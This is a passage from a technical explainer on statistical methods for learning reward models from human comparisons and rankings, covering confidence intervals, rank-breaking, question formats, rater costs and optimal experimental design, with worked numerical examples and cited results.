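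Suppose the learner has 900 comparisons of ten equally good items. If the learner compares all 45 pairs 20 times each, the estimated gap between any two items has a standard error of 0.20. In a star design, the learner compares one central item with each of the other nine 100 times, and the estimated gap between two outer items has a standard error of 0.28. In a chain design, the learner compares each item with the next 100 times. Errors accumulate along the chain, so the estimated gap between its two ends has a standard error of 0.60. With 100 items and still 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error for the two ends of the chain rises to 1.99, while the standard error for two outer items of the star stays at 0.28.

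Shah and colleagues also find that the error depends on n and d in the same way for numerical scores as for choices between two options, even though a score seems to carry more information. Which kind of answer works better depends on how noisy each is, and people's difficulty with numerical scores is a reason to prefer comparisons.

### When earlier answers influence later questions

The argument so far fails if the learner looks at the answers while collecting them. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the learner computes a 95% interval for the gap at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero. The chance of wrongly declaring a winner is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the learner keeps checking indefinitely. Each interval is valid for a number of comparisons fixed in advance, but here the learner stops because the data look extreme.

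Choosing the questions adaptively causes a second difficulty. Suppose the learner first compares A with B, and then compares the winner with C. If the second question is "A or C?", A must have won the first comparison. The first answer is therefore no longer random given the list of questions, so we cannot treat the answers as independent draws in the proof. This difficulty arises when learners use earlier answers to choose informative questions or to show good options.

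The remedy is easiest to understand as a bet. A forecaster is any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible answers after the learner has picked a question and before the person responds. Let q_s be the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that then occurred in round s, and let p_s be its true probability. Define

M_t = (q_1/p_1) × (q_2/p_2) × … × (q_t/p_t).

This is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets according to the forecasts at fair odds. Given everything up to round t − 1, the expected value of q_t/p_t is the sum of p × q/p over the possible answers. This equals the sum of the forecast probabilities, which is 1, so expected wealth stays the same however the learner chose the question. M_t is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, a process that never goes below zero and whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

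Ville's inequality states that such a process, started at 1, has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ. Because the bets are fair, expected wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability q, that outcome contributes at least q/δ to the expectation, so q is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20.

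The learner does not know the true parameter, but can compute what M_t would be for each candidate θ. The confidence set keeps the candidates for which this wealth is below 1/δ. Taking logarithms, these are all the θ that satisfy

loss(θ) < forecaster's loss + log(1/δ),

where the forecaster's loss is the sum of −log q_s over the rounds so far. The true parameter satisfies this in every round at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner may stop at any time, for any reason, and may use the answers so far to pick the next question.

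### The 73-of-100 example again

The earlier estimate of 0.99, from 73 wins in 100, has a standard error of 0.23. The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.55 to 1.44.

For the always-valid interval, the forecaster gives a win for A the probability (A's wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2), counting only earlier comparisons. This probability starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed frequency. The forecaster's total loss over the 100 comparisons is 60.53, whatever the order of the wins, while the best fit has a loss of 58.33. The interval contains every gap with a loss below 60.53 + log 20 = 63.52. It runs from 0.30 to 1.77, or from 3.1 standard errors below the estimate to 3.4 above it.

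The always-valid interval is wider because it must remain valid whenever the learner checks it. At the same win rate, the learner needs about 300 comparisons to make it as narrow as the textbook interval is at 100. The number of standard errors it extends each way also grows slowly with the sample. It reaches about 3.9 after 10,000 comparisons, although each standard error is then a tenth as large as at 100.

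The forecaster's loss was 2.20 higher than that of the best fixed gap. For one parameter, this excess grows like half the logarithm of the number of rounds, t. For d parameters, good forecasters have an excess of order d log t, so the confidence set extends about √(d log t + log(1/δ)) standard errors. The fixed-data bound contains d without the logarithm.

Running a good forecaster can be harder than fitting the model. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2023) builds a confidence set without running one. It needs only a proof that there is a forecaster whose loss never exceeds the best fit's by more than R. The learner then keeps every θ whose loss exceeds the best fit's by at most R plus a log(1/δ) term. In "Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion", "regret" is the forecasting-theory term for the forecaster's excess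 loss, not lost utility.

Because the loss is convex, the parameters whose loss is below any given threshold form a convex set, and finding the highest plausible utility of an option is a convex problem. Learners solve such problems repeatedly when they act on the highest plausible value while exploring, or on the lowest when the data are fixed. *A Tractable Online Learning Algorithm for the Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandit* (Agrawal, Tulabandhula and Avadhanula, 2020) extended confidence sets defined by the loss from yes-or-no answers to choices from an offered set.

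### Why the smallest slope does so much damage

If utilities lie between −5 and 5, two options can differ by up to 10. At that difference, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, the slope is 0.000045, and κ is 22,028. The fixed-data bound uses this slope for every comparison, including those between well-matched options, where the slope is about 0.2.

The result is useless in the 73-of-100 example. With 95% probability, A's observed win frequency is within about 0.1 of its true win probability. The proof multiplies this error by 2κ, which guarantees only that the estimated utility gap is within about 4,300 of the truth, although the assumption about utilities already limits the gap to 10.

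The problem is worse with offered sets. Papers on MNL choices define κ through the product of the probabilities of choosing a given option and of choosing nothing. Both probabilities are tiny when the given option is poor and the others are very good, which makes κ large. Lee and Oh put κ at order K²e^{3B}. For five options with utilities between −5 and 5 and v0 = 1, it is about 52 million. A 2021 interval by Oh and Iyengar had a width proportional to κ. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL* that it also required the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix to be at least κ⁴d². Even with κ at 22,028, that takes more than 10¹⁷ observations.

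### How self-concordance helps

The logistic slope σ(1 − σ) can be tiny at some utility differences even if it is not tiny at those in the data. To use this, a proof has to show that the slope at the true utility difference is similar to the slope at the estimated one. The derivative of σ(1 − σ) is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), and 1 − 2σ lies between −1 and 1. The logarithm of the slope therefore changes no faster than the utility difference, so changing the difference by h changes the slope by at most a factor of e^|h|. This property is called self-concordance.

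For example, the slope is 0.197 at a difference of 1. At 1.5 it must be at least 0.197 × e^{−0.5} = 0.119, and its actual value is 0.149. An estimate of the difference that is off by 0.5 therefore still gives a usable estimate of the curvature, even though the slope is close to zero at differences of 10.

The earlier proof can now use the actual curvature. Let H be the sum of the matrices slope · z_i z_iᵀ at the true parameter, and let h be the largest error in any predicted gap. Because the slopes between θ* and θ̂ shrink by at most e^h, the second-order part of the change in total loss is at least

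ΔᵀHΔ/(2 + h).

The rest of the argument also works with H in place of Σ. The covariance matrix of the total score is H, so the score's average squared size, measured with H⁻¹, is d. The estimation error, measured with H, is therefore at most (2 + h) times a term of order √d. With utilities between −5 and 5, h is at most 20, so the factor is at most 22, compared with the earlier 2κ = 44,056. If the errors are small, the factor is close to 2.

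Lee and Oh prove a similar result for choices from an offered set. If no option's utility changes by more than h, the curvature matrix changes by at most a factor of exp(3√2 · h). Earlier versions measured the change by the Euclidean length of the vector of utility changes, which can grow with the number of options. Lee and Oh remove K from the radius by using only the largest change.

Lopsided comparisons still give wide intervals because they contribute little to H. Self-concordance only removes the need to treat every comparison in the proof as if it were as lopsided as possible.

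### How the radius has improved

Several papers have sharpened these bounds since 2020. In the table, a radius of r means that the error in the predicted utility of an option with features x is at most r · √(xᵀH⁻¹x), so r is the number of standard errors, up to constants and a small ridge term in H. The entry for Lee, Yun and Jun is instead the amount by which a parameter's loss may exceed the best fit's, which corresponds roughly to r². N is the number of options, and the last column gives the computation needed for a new estimate.

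| Work | Questions | Radius, up to constants | Role of B, K and κ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, 2020 | Two outcomes, fixed in advance | √log(t/δ) | None in the radius, but needs enough initial data | One fit to all data |
| Lee, Yun and Jun, 2023 | Adaptive | Excess loss of d log(Bt) + B log(1/δ) | B, but no κ | Refit to all data; their multinomial algorithm is intractable |
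| Lee and Oh, 2024 | Adaptive, offered sets | B√d · log t · log K | B and log K, but no κ | Constant per round |
| Lee and Oh, 2025, online | Adaptive, offered sets | √(d log t) + B√d | B only in the term that does not grow; no K; κ affects the warm-up | Constant per round |
| Lee and Oh, 2025, maximum likelihood | Adaptive, offered sets | √(d log(Bt)) | Only log B | Grows in proportion to t |
| Han and colleagues, 2025, with Zhang and colleagues' constants | Offered sets, fixed in advance | √log(N/δ) | None in the radius, but needs enough initial data | One fit to all data |

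Lee and Oh (2025) use the betting argument to improve their 2024 bound. Their forecaster averages the model's choice probabilities over a normal distribution centred on the current estimate. The 2024 proof bounded the forecaster's performance with an inequality that requires no forecast probability to be too close to zero. To ensure this, they mixed in some uniform probability, which introduced factors of log t and log K into the bound. The betting argument instead uses Ville's inequality, which doesn't have this requirement.

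Warm-up rounds also limit the factor of 2 + h by keeping h small. The learner maintains a separate warm-up estimate. Whenever some option's utility is too uncertain, the learner offers only the most uncertain option and updates the warm-up estimate with the answer. In all other rounds, the main estimate must stay within the region that the warm-up data allow, where no utility is off by more than about 0.24 and the estimated curvature is therefore within a factor of e of the true curvature. However, the bound on the number of warm-up rounds is proportional to κ, which no longer appears in the radius.

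The table's first and last rows have no √d. This matters a great deal for reward models, since √d is 64 with 4,096 features. The other rows include √d because their bounds cover every direction in the feature space at once. For one option chosen in advance, the error is close to a weighted sum of independent terms, whose spread does not depend on d. Covering N such options widens the bound by a factor of only √log N. Han, Blanchet and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Confidence Regions and Optimal Algorithms*, obtained such a region for MNL choices without explicit dependence on κ, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to products whose prices also vary.

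The proof of these narrower intervals requires the answers to be independent given the questions. If earlier answers influence later questions, the weights in the sum depend on the answers, and the terms are no longer independent. A learner who chooses questions adaptively therefore cannot use the intervals directly, though some algorithms restore independence by dividing the rounds into groups.

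Zhang and colleagues also require the utility of every option in the data to be known precisely already, with √(xᵀH⁻¹x) at most 1/(144 · √(d log(N/δ))). If each question offers one option against the outside option, the slope is at most 0.25. With ten features, 1,000 options with feature vectors of length 1, and δ = 0.05, the condition then requires more than 8 million questions. The resulting interval extends about 16 × √log(N/δ) standard errors on each side, or about 50 in this example. The theorem establishes how the error depends on the number of features, but its constants are too large to use with a realistic dataset.

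The same is true of the adaptive bounds. In the 73-of-100 example with B = 5, the constants in Lee and Oh's online proof give a half-width of about 9. Their maximum-likelihood formula gives an interval from −0.03 to 2.20, which includes zero and so does not establish that A is better than B. The likelihood-ratio set built from the actual forecasts runs from 0.30 to 1.77, with the same guarantee and no assumption about the value of B. A learner who can run a forecaster on the data should use the forecaster's actual loss instead of a worst-case bound on it.

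## How many options to show in one question

A learner can show two options and ask which is better, or show K options and ask for either the best one or a complete ranking. Showing more options gives more information per question, but much less than asking about each implied pair separately. A ranking of nine options implies 36 pairwise comparisons, but under the Plackett-Luce model it gives only about as much information as 12 separate ones. It also takes a person longer, so the best K depends on how much time the extra options add.

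### Information in one question

Fisher information is the expected curvature of the loss at the true parameters. In large samples, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is the inverse of the information, so doubling the information per question halves the number of questions needed for a given variance. The formats are easiest to compare when the K options have equal utilities and each has its own parameter. The options are then interchangeable, so the information matrices of the different formats are multiples of one another, and the ratio of their traces gives the relative information per question.

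Suppose a person chooses from m options. The curvature matrix is the covariance matrix of the features, which here are indicators of the chosen option. Each indicator equals 1 with probability 1/m, so its variance is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), and the m variances add up to 1 − 1/m. The diagonal sums are therefore:

- 1/2 for a pair
- 1 − 1/K for a best-of-K choice
- (1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K for a full ranking, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

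Dividing these sums by 1/2 gives the equivalent number of pairs drawn at random from the same K options. A best-of-K choice is worth 2(1 − 1/K) pairs, and a full ranking is worth 2(K − H_K). The table also shows how many pairs a ranking is worth after rank-breaking.

| K | Pairs implied by a ranking | Worth of a full ranking | Worth after rank-breaking | Worth of a best-of-K choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
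| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

The ratios change little when the utilities are unequal. For answers A, B and C with utilities 1, 0 and −1, a full ranking gives as much information as 2.5 random pairs, measured by the diagonal sums, and a best-of-three choice gives as much as 1.5.

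A best-of-K choice gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, however many options the learner shows, because it does not reveal the order of the losers. A full ranking gives more, but its information grows in proportion to K, while the number of pairs it orders grows like K². To see why, suppose the person could report the noisy utility of every option. With Gumbel noise, those K numbers would be worth 2(K − 1) pairwise comparisons. The ranking is computed from the same numbers, so it cannot contain more information than they do. For nine options, the limit is 16 comparisons, and the ranking is worth 12.3.

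Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use an oracle of this kind to bound the error of any estimator. They also prove a sharper bound for unbiased estimators. If n people each rank K out of N items, the worst-case total squared error in the utilities is at least

(N − 1)² / [n · (K − H_K)],

which contains the same K − H_K as the count above. With 100 items and 1,000 questions, the smallest possible root-mean-square error per item is 0.44 for pairs, 0.23 for rankings of four and 0.13 for rankings of nine.

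### What rank-breaking loses

At equal utilities, the rank-breaking estimator depends only on how many of the other options each option beats. An option is equally likely to take any of the K places, so the number it beats has variance (K² − 1)/12. If the K − 1 comparisons were independent coin flips, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The earlier correction to standard software's error bars comes from the ratio of these variances, (K + 1)/3. The comparisons are correlated because they share a noise term. If the person happens to overrate A, A gains against every other option.

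The fourth column of the table is the number of implied pairs, K(K − 1)/2, divided by (K + 1)/3. Rank-breaking keeps 94% of the information in a ranking of four and 87.5% in a ranking of nine, and the share approaches 75% as rankings get longer. A learner who uses rank-breaking therefore needs about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the full ranking loss.

Rank-breaking loses information because of how it scores each place. For four options of equal utility, it gives the places evenly spaced scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The full ranking loss gives them 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the step from third place to last is three times the step from first to second. Gumbel noise has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so a poor option is more likely to come first by luck than a good one is to come last. In the example with A, B and C, C comes first 9%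 of the time and A comes last 5% of the time. The full ranking loss uses this asymmetry. Whether people's mistakes have the same asymmetry is an empirical question, and raters may well take less care over the bottom of a list than over the top. With few options, a learner who doubts the noise model loses little information by breaking the rankings into pairs.

A simulation by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with these efficiencies. They drew features and parameters from a three-dimensional normal distribution and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options. Both estimators converged as the number of rankings grew. The full ranking loss gave the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine options.

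The discussion so far assumes complete rankings. When the answer is only a partial order, Khetan and Oh (2016) warn in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that using every pair it implies gives an estimate whose error does not vanish even with unlimited data. Suppose the true utility gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, and raters name only the worst of the three. They name C 70% of the time, B 24% and A 5%. Each answer implies that the other two options beat the one named, but fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs gives gaps of 1.52 between A and B and 1.05 between B and C. Asking for the best option avoids this problem. Under IIA, the odds that A is chosen over B are the same in the larger set as in a pair, so the learner can safely record the winner as beating each of the other options.

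Hajek and colleagues also analyse a more cautious method, which splits each ranking into K/2 pairs (rounded down) that share no options. These pairs are independent, so ordinary error bars are correct. Hajek and colleagues show that this method, like ordinary rank-breaking, is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But constant factors matter in practice, and the four disjoint pairs from a ranking of nine options hold only about a third of its information.

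### Winners only, or the whole order

Shops usually observe only best-of-K choices, since a customer buys one product and does not rank the rest. The number of products offered also affects a shop's revenue. A laboratory that pays raters can ask for either a best-of-K choice or a ranking, and several theorems compare the two.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner who wants a nearly best item out of N, within a tolerance ε and with failure probability at most δ. If each question reveals only the winner, the learner needs on the order of

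(N/ε²) · log(1/δ)

questions, whatever the size of the set. Sets of 50 are no better than pairs at this level of precision. If people instead rank their top m options, the lower bound falls by a factor of m. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), the same two researchers give algorithms that order all N items from such top-m answers, with a number of questions that also falls by a factor of m.

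The information count explains both results. Each additional place in the ranking is one more MNL choice, which gives as much information as up to two pairwise comparisons. With nine options, the winner gives as much information as 1.8 pairwise comparisons, the top three in order as much as 5.2, and the complete order as much as 12.3. Asking for the top few is therefore a reasonable compromise when raters can easily identify the good answers but would find the bad ones hard to rank.

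Alovisetti and colleagues find a larger difference between the formats. Their learner shows the same set of options in every question and wants a ranking that misorders only pairs whose utilities differ by less than ε. The noise need not be Gumbel. It can have any log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal and Gumbel distributions, with variance at most V. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions needed in the worst case is of order

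V/ε² for full rankings, and V/(P_min · ε²) for winners only,

where P_min is the probability that the least popular option wins. The paper proves matching lower bounds for both.

The full-ranking algorithm counts how often each option finishes ahead of each other option. If two utilities differ by a small ε, the better option finishes ahead with probability at least 1/2 + ε/(2√(6V)). Estimating this probability with an error proportional to ε takes about 1/ε² rankings, and every ranking provides a comparison for every pair. If the algorithm sees only the winners, it has to compare how often each option wins. Estimating these frequencies with a relative error of order ε takes about 1/ε² wins for every option, and an option that wins with probability P_min needs about 1/(P_min ε²) questions to get that many wins.

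For A, B and C, P_min is 0.090, so the second formula is 11 times the first. If C's utility were −3 instead of −1, P_min would be 0.013 and the ratio would be 76. Even when all K options have equal utility, P_min is 1/K, so the ratio is K.

Saha and Gopalan's rate for ordering the items from winners has no such factor, because they define the tolerance differently, measuring errors in the strength exp(u). Two options with utilities −4 and −5 have strengths of 0.018 and 0.007, so with a tolerance of 0.05 Saha and Gopalan accept either order, even though people would prefer the better option 73% of the time. Alovisetti and colleagues count the wrong order as an error.

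The strength criterion is often adequate for training a language model, because the trained policy's probabilities depend on exp(reward/β) and confusing two very unlikely answers therefore does little damage. A learner who wants a reward model to grade weak answers, for example to monitor a poor model's progress, needs the stricter criterion and should not rely on winners alone.

### Do error bounds improve with K?

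With linear utilities, the early theorems did not show any benefit from longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full ranking loss contains a factor of K², which they consider loose. This factor makes the bound five times larger for rankings of nine than for the same number of rankings of four, whereas by the information count the error should fall by a factor of 1.8. Their bound for rank-breaking does not contain K, so judged by these bounds alone, rank-breaking looks better, even though it is less efficient in large samples. According to a comparison by Lee and colleagues, two later analyses of learners that choose their own questions gave bounds proportional to K³.

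Lee and colleagues were the first to prove that a learner's suboptimality gap shrinks as the rankings get longer. In each round of their problem, a prompt arrives at random, the learner picks up to K of the available answers, and the rater ranks them. After T rounds the learner returns a policy. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, gives each possible set S the score

f(S) = (1/|S|) · [sum over pairs a, b in S of slope(a, b) · zᵀH⁻¹z],

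where |S| is the number of answers in S, z = φ(a) − φ(b), and H is the curvature matrix from earlier rounds plus a ridge term. The factor zᵀH⁻¹z measures how uncertain the learner is about the utility gap between a and b, and the slope discounts lopsided pairs. This is the version for rank-breaking. The version for the full ranking loss averages over possible rankings and takes more computation.

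Scoring every set would be impractical, so M-AUPO starts with the highest-scoring pair and keeps adding the answer that raises the score most. It stops at K answers, or earlier if every addition would lower the score. If all slopes were equal, f(S) would be proportional to the sum of squared distances of the answers from their average, with distance measured by H⁻¹, and adding an answer never lowers that sum. M-AUPO therefore stops before K only when the remaining answers would mostly produce lopsided comparisons.

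Up to logarithmic factors and powers of B, the suboptimality gap of M-AUPO is at most of order

(d/T) · √(1/|S₁| + … + 1/|S_T|),

plus a term of order e^{6B} · d²/T for the rank-breaking version. (A separate treatment of the early rounds keeps this exponential factor out of the main term.) If every set has K answers, the main term is d/√(KT). Lee and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a gap below order d/(K√T). They describe the two bounds as matching, but they differ by a factor of √K, which is 3 for rankings of nine.

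The lower bound is probably the loose one. A ranking cannot contain more information than the K noisy utilities behind it, and that information grows only in proportion to K. This suggests that the error falls like 1/√K. If so, M-AUPO already has the best possible dependence on K, and it should be possible to prove a lower bound of d/√(KT).

Because the gap is of order d/√(KT), the learner needs about d²/(Kg²) questions to reach a given gap g. Each question contains K answers, so raters must read about d²/g² answers in total, whatever K is. Longer rankings therefore reduce the number of questions, but they reduce the total reading by at most a constant factor. By the information count, a ranking of four gives 1.9 times as much information per answer read as a pair does, a ranking of nine gives 2.7 times as much, and no ranking gives more than 4 times as much. A best-of-K choice with K greater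 than 2 gives less information per answer read than a pair.

### Experiments with simulated raters

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on synthetic data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible answers. The gap shrank steadily as K rose from 2 to 10. After 200 rounds with K = 5, it was 0.02 with rank-breaking and 0.04 with the full ranking loss, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 when the learner picked the five answers at random. Rank-breaking probably did better because, with the full ranking loss, M-AUPO had to approximate the average over rankings using five random samples. The result therefore does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that the full ranking loss extracts more information from the same data. Rank-breaking was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds with K = 10, compared with 6.9 seconds for the full ranking loss.

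The other experiments used 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets, TREC-DL and NECTAR. TREC-DL has 100 candidate answers per question, and NECTAR has seven. The 2,048 features came from a small language model, Gemma-2B. The gap again fell as K rose from 2 to 7. The table gives the rescaled gaps after 20,000 rounds with K = 3.

| Way of choosing the answers | TREC-DL | NECTAR |
|---|---|---|
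| M-AUPO | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Three at random | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| The current best answer and a random one | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| DopeWolfe, a method designed for a single prompt | 0.58 | 0.23 |

With K = 7, M-AUPO showed an average of 6.98 answers on TREC-DL but 4.76 on NECTAR, where only seven were available.

In these experiments, a reward model built on Mistral-7B, not a person, supplied the utilities that generated the rankings, so a longer list could not make the rankings less reliable. The comparison across K also held the number of questions fixed, so the learner with K = 7 used about 3.5 times as many answers as the learner with K = 2 on TREC-DL and 2.4 times as many on NECTAR. The experiments are evidence that M-AUPO works, but not that its bound explains why, because the theorem guarantees little at this scale. With 2,048 features, K = 3 and 20,000 rounds, d/√(KT) is 8.4 before any constants,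 while the largest possible gap is 2 if B = 1.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) found much less benefit when they trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. The model GPT-5.6 Luna compared or ranked pictures of the arm's attempts by how close each was to finishing the task. Every method got four questions in each of 182 training rounds, with pictures drawn at random from past attempts. The table shows the average final success rate over five runs.

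| Question and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, full loss | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, rank-breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, full loss | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, rank-breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, full loss | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, rank-breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of five has more than five times the information of a pairwise comparison, but the longer rankings did not consistently improve the results. The averages are very noisy, with standard errors up to 22 percentage points. The full ranking loss and rank-breaking did not differ significantly in any of the nine matched comparisons. The smallest p-value, for the button task with rankings of five, was 0.045 before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.405 afterwards.

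Something other than the amount of feedback may have limited the arm. When the simulator's true reward replaced the learned one, the arm closed the door every time and pressed the button in 88% of attempts, so the learned rewards had plenty of room to improve. But GPT-5.6 Luna's mistakes may not follow the Plackett-Luce model, and more rankings would not help if it systematically misread the pictures. Reducing the feedback did seem to lower the drawer success rate, from 89% with four pairs per round to 49% with the full loss and 55% with rank-breaking when each round had one ranking of three, worth 2.3 pairs. Even this difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

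### What a ranking costs a person

Answering a question takes time to read the options and time to decide between them. Longer rankings reduce the reading time per comparison, since the rater reads each answer once and then compares it with all the others, but they do not make each decision faster. Sorting four answers by comparing two at a time takes up to five decisions, and sorting nine takes up to 19, while the resulting rankings are worth 3.8 and 12.3 random pairs. If deciding takes most of the time, the learner would do better to ask for five or 19 separate pairs.

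When answers are long, reading them seems to take most of a rater's time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult query, and the paper suggests that much of this time went on careful reading. If all of it did, at 210 seconds per answer, ranking four answers would take 14 minutes and ranking nine would take 31. In an hour, a rater would then provide as much information as 8.6 random pairs by comparing pairs, 16.5 by ranking four answers at a time, 23.6 by ranking nine, and only 6.4 by choosing the best of four. The ranking figures are upper limits because they allow no time for sorting.

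People can judge short items in seconds. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an early experiment that collected 900 comparisons of short robot clips in under an hour, or less than four seconds each. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds to rate how well a single caption described an image. Comparisons were not significantly faster, partly because they involve about twice as much reading, but the participants found them more natural and less ambiguous.

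The other drawback of a longer list is that it can add noise. If the noise becomes s times as large, the information about u falls by a factor of s². The gain per answer read disappears if the noise rises by 38% for a ranking of four, or by 66% for a ranking of nine. Doubling the noise would cancel the gain for a ranking of any length.

There is little direct evidence on how noise grows with K. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant because of psychological research on the limits of memory, and cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options. Katkuri and colleagues note that people may struggle to fully rank several candidates that differ only subtly, which they see as one reason pairs remain popular. Lee and colleagues consider lists of 30 or more impractical for human raters.

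A learner can measure the effect in a pilot study by asking similar raters about the same answers, some in pairs and some in rankings of K, and fitting the utilities separately for each format. If the utility gaps fitted to the rankings are, for example, 0.7 times those fitted to the pairs, the noise in the rankings is about 1.4 times as large, and rankings of four are no longer worth the effort. The method assumes that longer lists change only the scale of the noise and not people's opinions.

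InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers, while HH-RLHF and Tülu 3 used pairs. Without a pilot study, three to five answers is a sensible range for human raters reading long texts. Ranking four answers gives nearly twice as much information per answer read as comparing pairs. Ranking nine raises this by another 43%, but raters must keep more than twice as many answers in mind. When a language model does the ranking, fatigue is not a concern, and the limit is how accurately it can judge many answers at once.

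Asking readers to mark passages can also provide more data without lengthening the list. In the study of long answers, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds instead of 419. The researchers used each disliked passage to create an extra training pair, which raised the average number of pairs per question from 1 to 10.4. Those pairs come from one person's reading of two answers, so they are unlikely to contain ten times the information, but the marking added only 9% to the time.

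Kompatscher and colleagues let people sort simulated robot movements into two groups and say which group was better. In an evaluation with expert users, this produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. But preferences from the same group comparison are not independent judgments. In a simulation that limited every method to the same number of preferences, comparing groups picked by the software led to worse policies than comparing pairs. Average results were best when the simulated user picked groups that covered the whole range from bad to good behaviour, but the advantage over pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

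## Which comparisons to ask for, and how many

A laboratory that pays raters to compare answers has to decide, before paying anyone, which pairs to show and how many comparisons to buy. It loses nothing by showing raters poor answers, so it can choose every pair for the information the comparison gives.

### Optimal design

Suppose the learner has a pool of pairs with known feature differences z. A design gives each pair a share of the comparisons, and V is the average of zzᵀ weighted by those shares. If every comparison has the same slope, then after n comparisons the predicted utility gap for a difference z has a squared standard error of

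zᵀV⁻¹z / (n · slope).

A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the confidence set. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs do both, and that the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z is then d, the number of features.

The proof starts with the average of zᵀV⁻¹z over pairs, weighted by their shares in the design. This average equals the trace of V⁻¹V, which is d, so the largest value is at least d. The derivative of log det V with respect to a pair's share is also zᵀV⁻¹z, so if some pair's value exceeded d, moving comparisons to that pair would raise the determinant. No pair's value can therefore exceed d when the determinant is at its maximum.

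Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues extend the theorem to lists of K answers in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* by summing zᵀV⁻¹z over the pairs in each list. Some optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, or 5,050 with d = 100 features, however large the pool is. The design does not depend on anyone's feedback, so the learner can compute it in advance and use the narrower confidence intervals that require independent feedback.

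In the earlier example with two features, 90 comparisons were about the number of correct points and 10 were about length, so zᵀV⁻¹z is 1.1 for points and 10 for length. The optimal design splits the comparisons 50–50, which makes both values 2. With slopes of 0.2, the standard error is then 0.32 for each weight, instead of 0.24 for points and 0.71 for length. If 90% of the pairs in the pool are about points, a learner who picks at random needs 500 comparisons to get the standard error for length down to 0.32.

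The advantage nearly disappears if the learner cares about average error over the pool. With random selection, the average of zᵀV⁻¹z over the pool is always d, by the same trace argument. In the example, it is 2 for both random selection and the 50–50 design. The best split for reducing average error is 75–25, which lowers the average to 1.6 and saves only 20% of the comparisons. Testing a reward model on held-out pairs from the training pool can therefore show little benefit from a design that greatly improves the estimates for unusual pairs.

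### One question at a time

The learner can also choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, propose a rule called APO. Under this rule, the learner scores every available pair by zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is the curvature matrix of the comparisons so far plus a ridge term, and asks about the pair with the highest score. In the two-feature example with equal slopes, APO alternates between points and length, which gives the 50–50 split.

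The resulting policy's suboptimality gap is at most of order d√(κ/T) on every prompt, up to logarithms and powers of B. The proof relies on the chosen pair in each round being at least as uncertain as any pair the final policy might get wrong. Each answer reduces the uncertainty in the direction of the question, so the scores of the chosen pairs add up to at most about κ · d · log T.

Das and colleagues also construct a case in which random selection fails. All but one of N prompts have the same feature difference, and the remaining prompt's difference points partly the opposite way. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random comparisons, there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never sees the odd prompt and sees the better answer win every time. Using the fitted reward, the learner then picks the wrong answer to the odd prompt and loses 9.2 units of utility there. The paper measures loss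 on the worst prompt, so the full 9.2 counts, although the average loss over all prompts is only 0.0009.

### Why the slope must be part of the criterion

So far, every comparison had the same slope. If slopes differ, a pair with a large feature difference can be a bad question because the answer is easy to predict. Suppose the only unknown is the weight on correct points, and its true value is 1. The information from one comparison is slope · z², where z is the difference in correct points.

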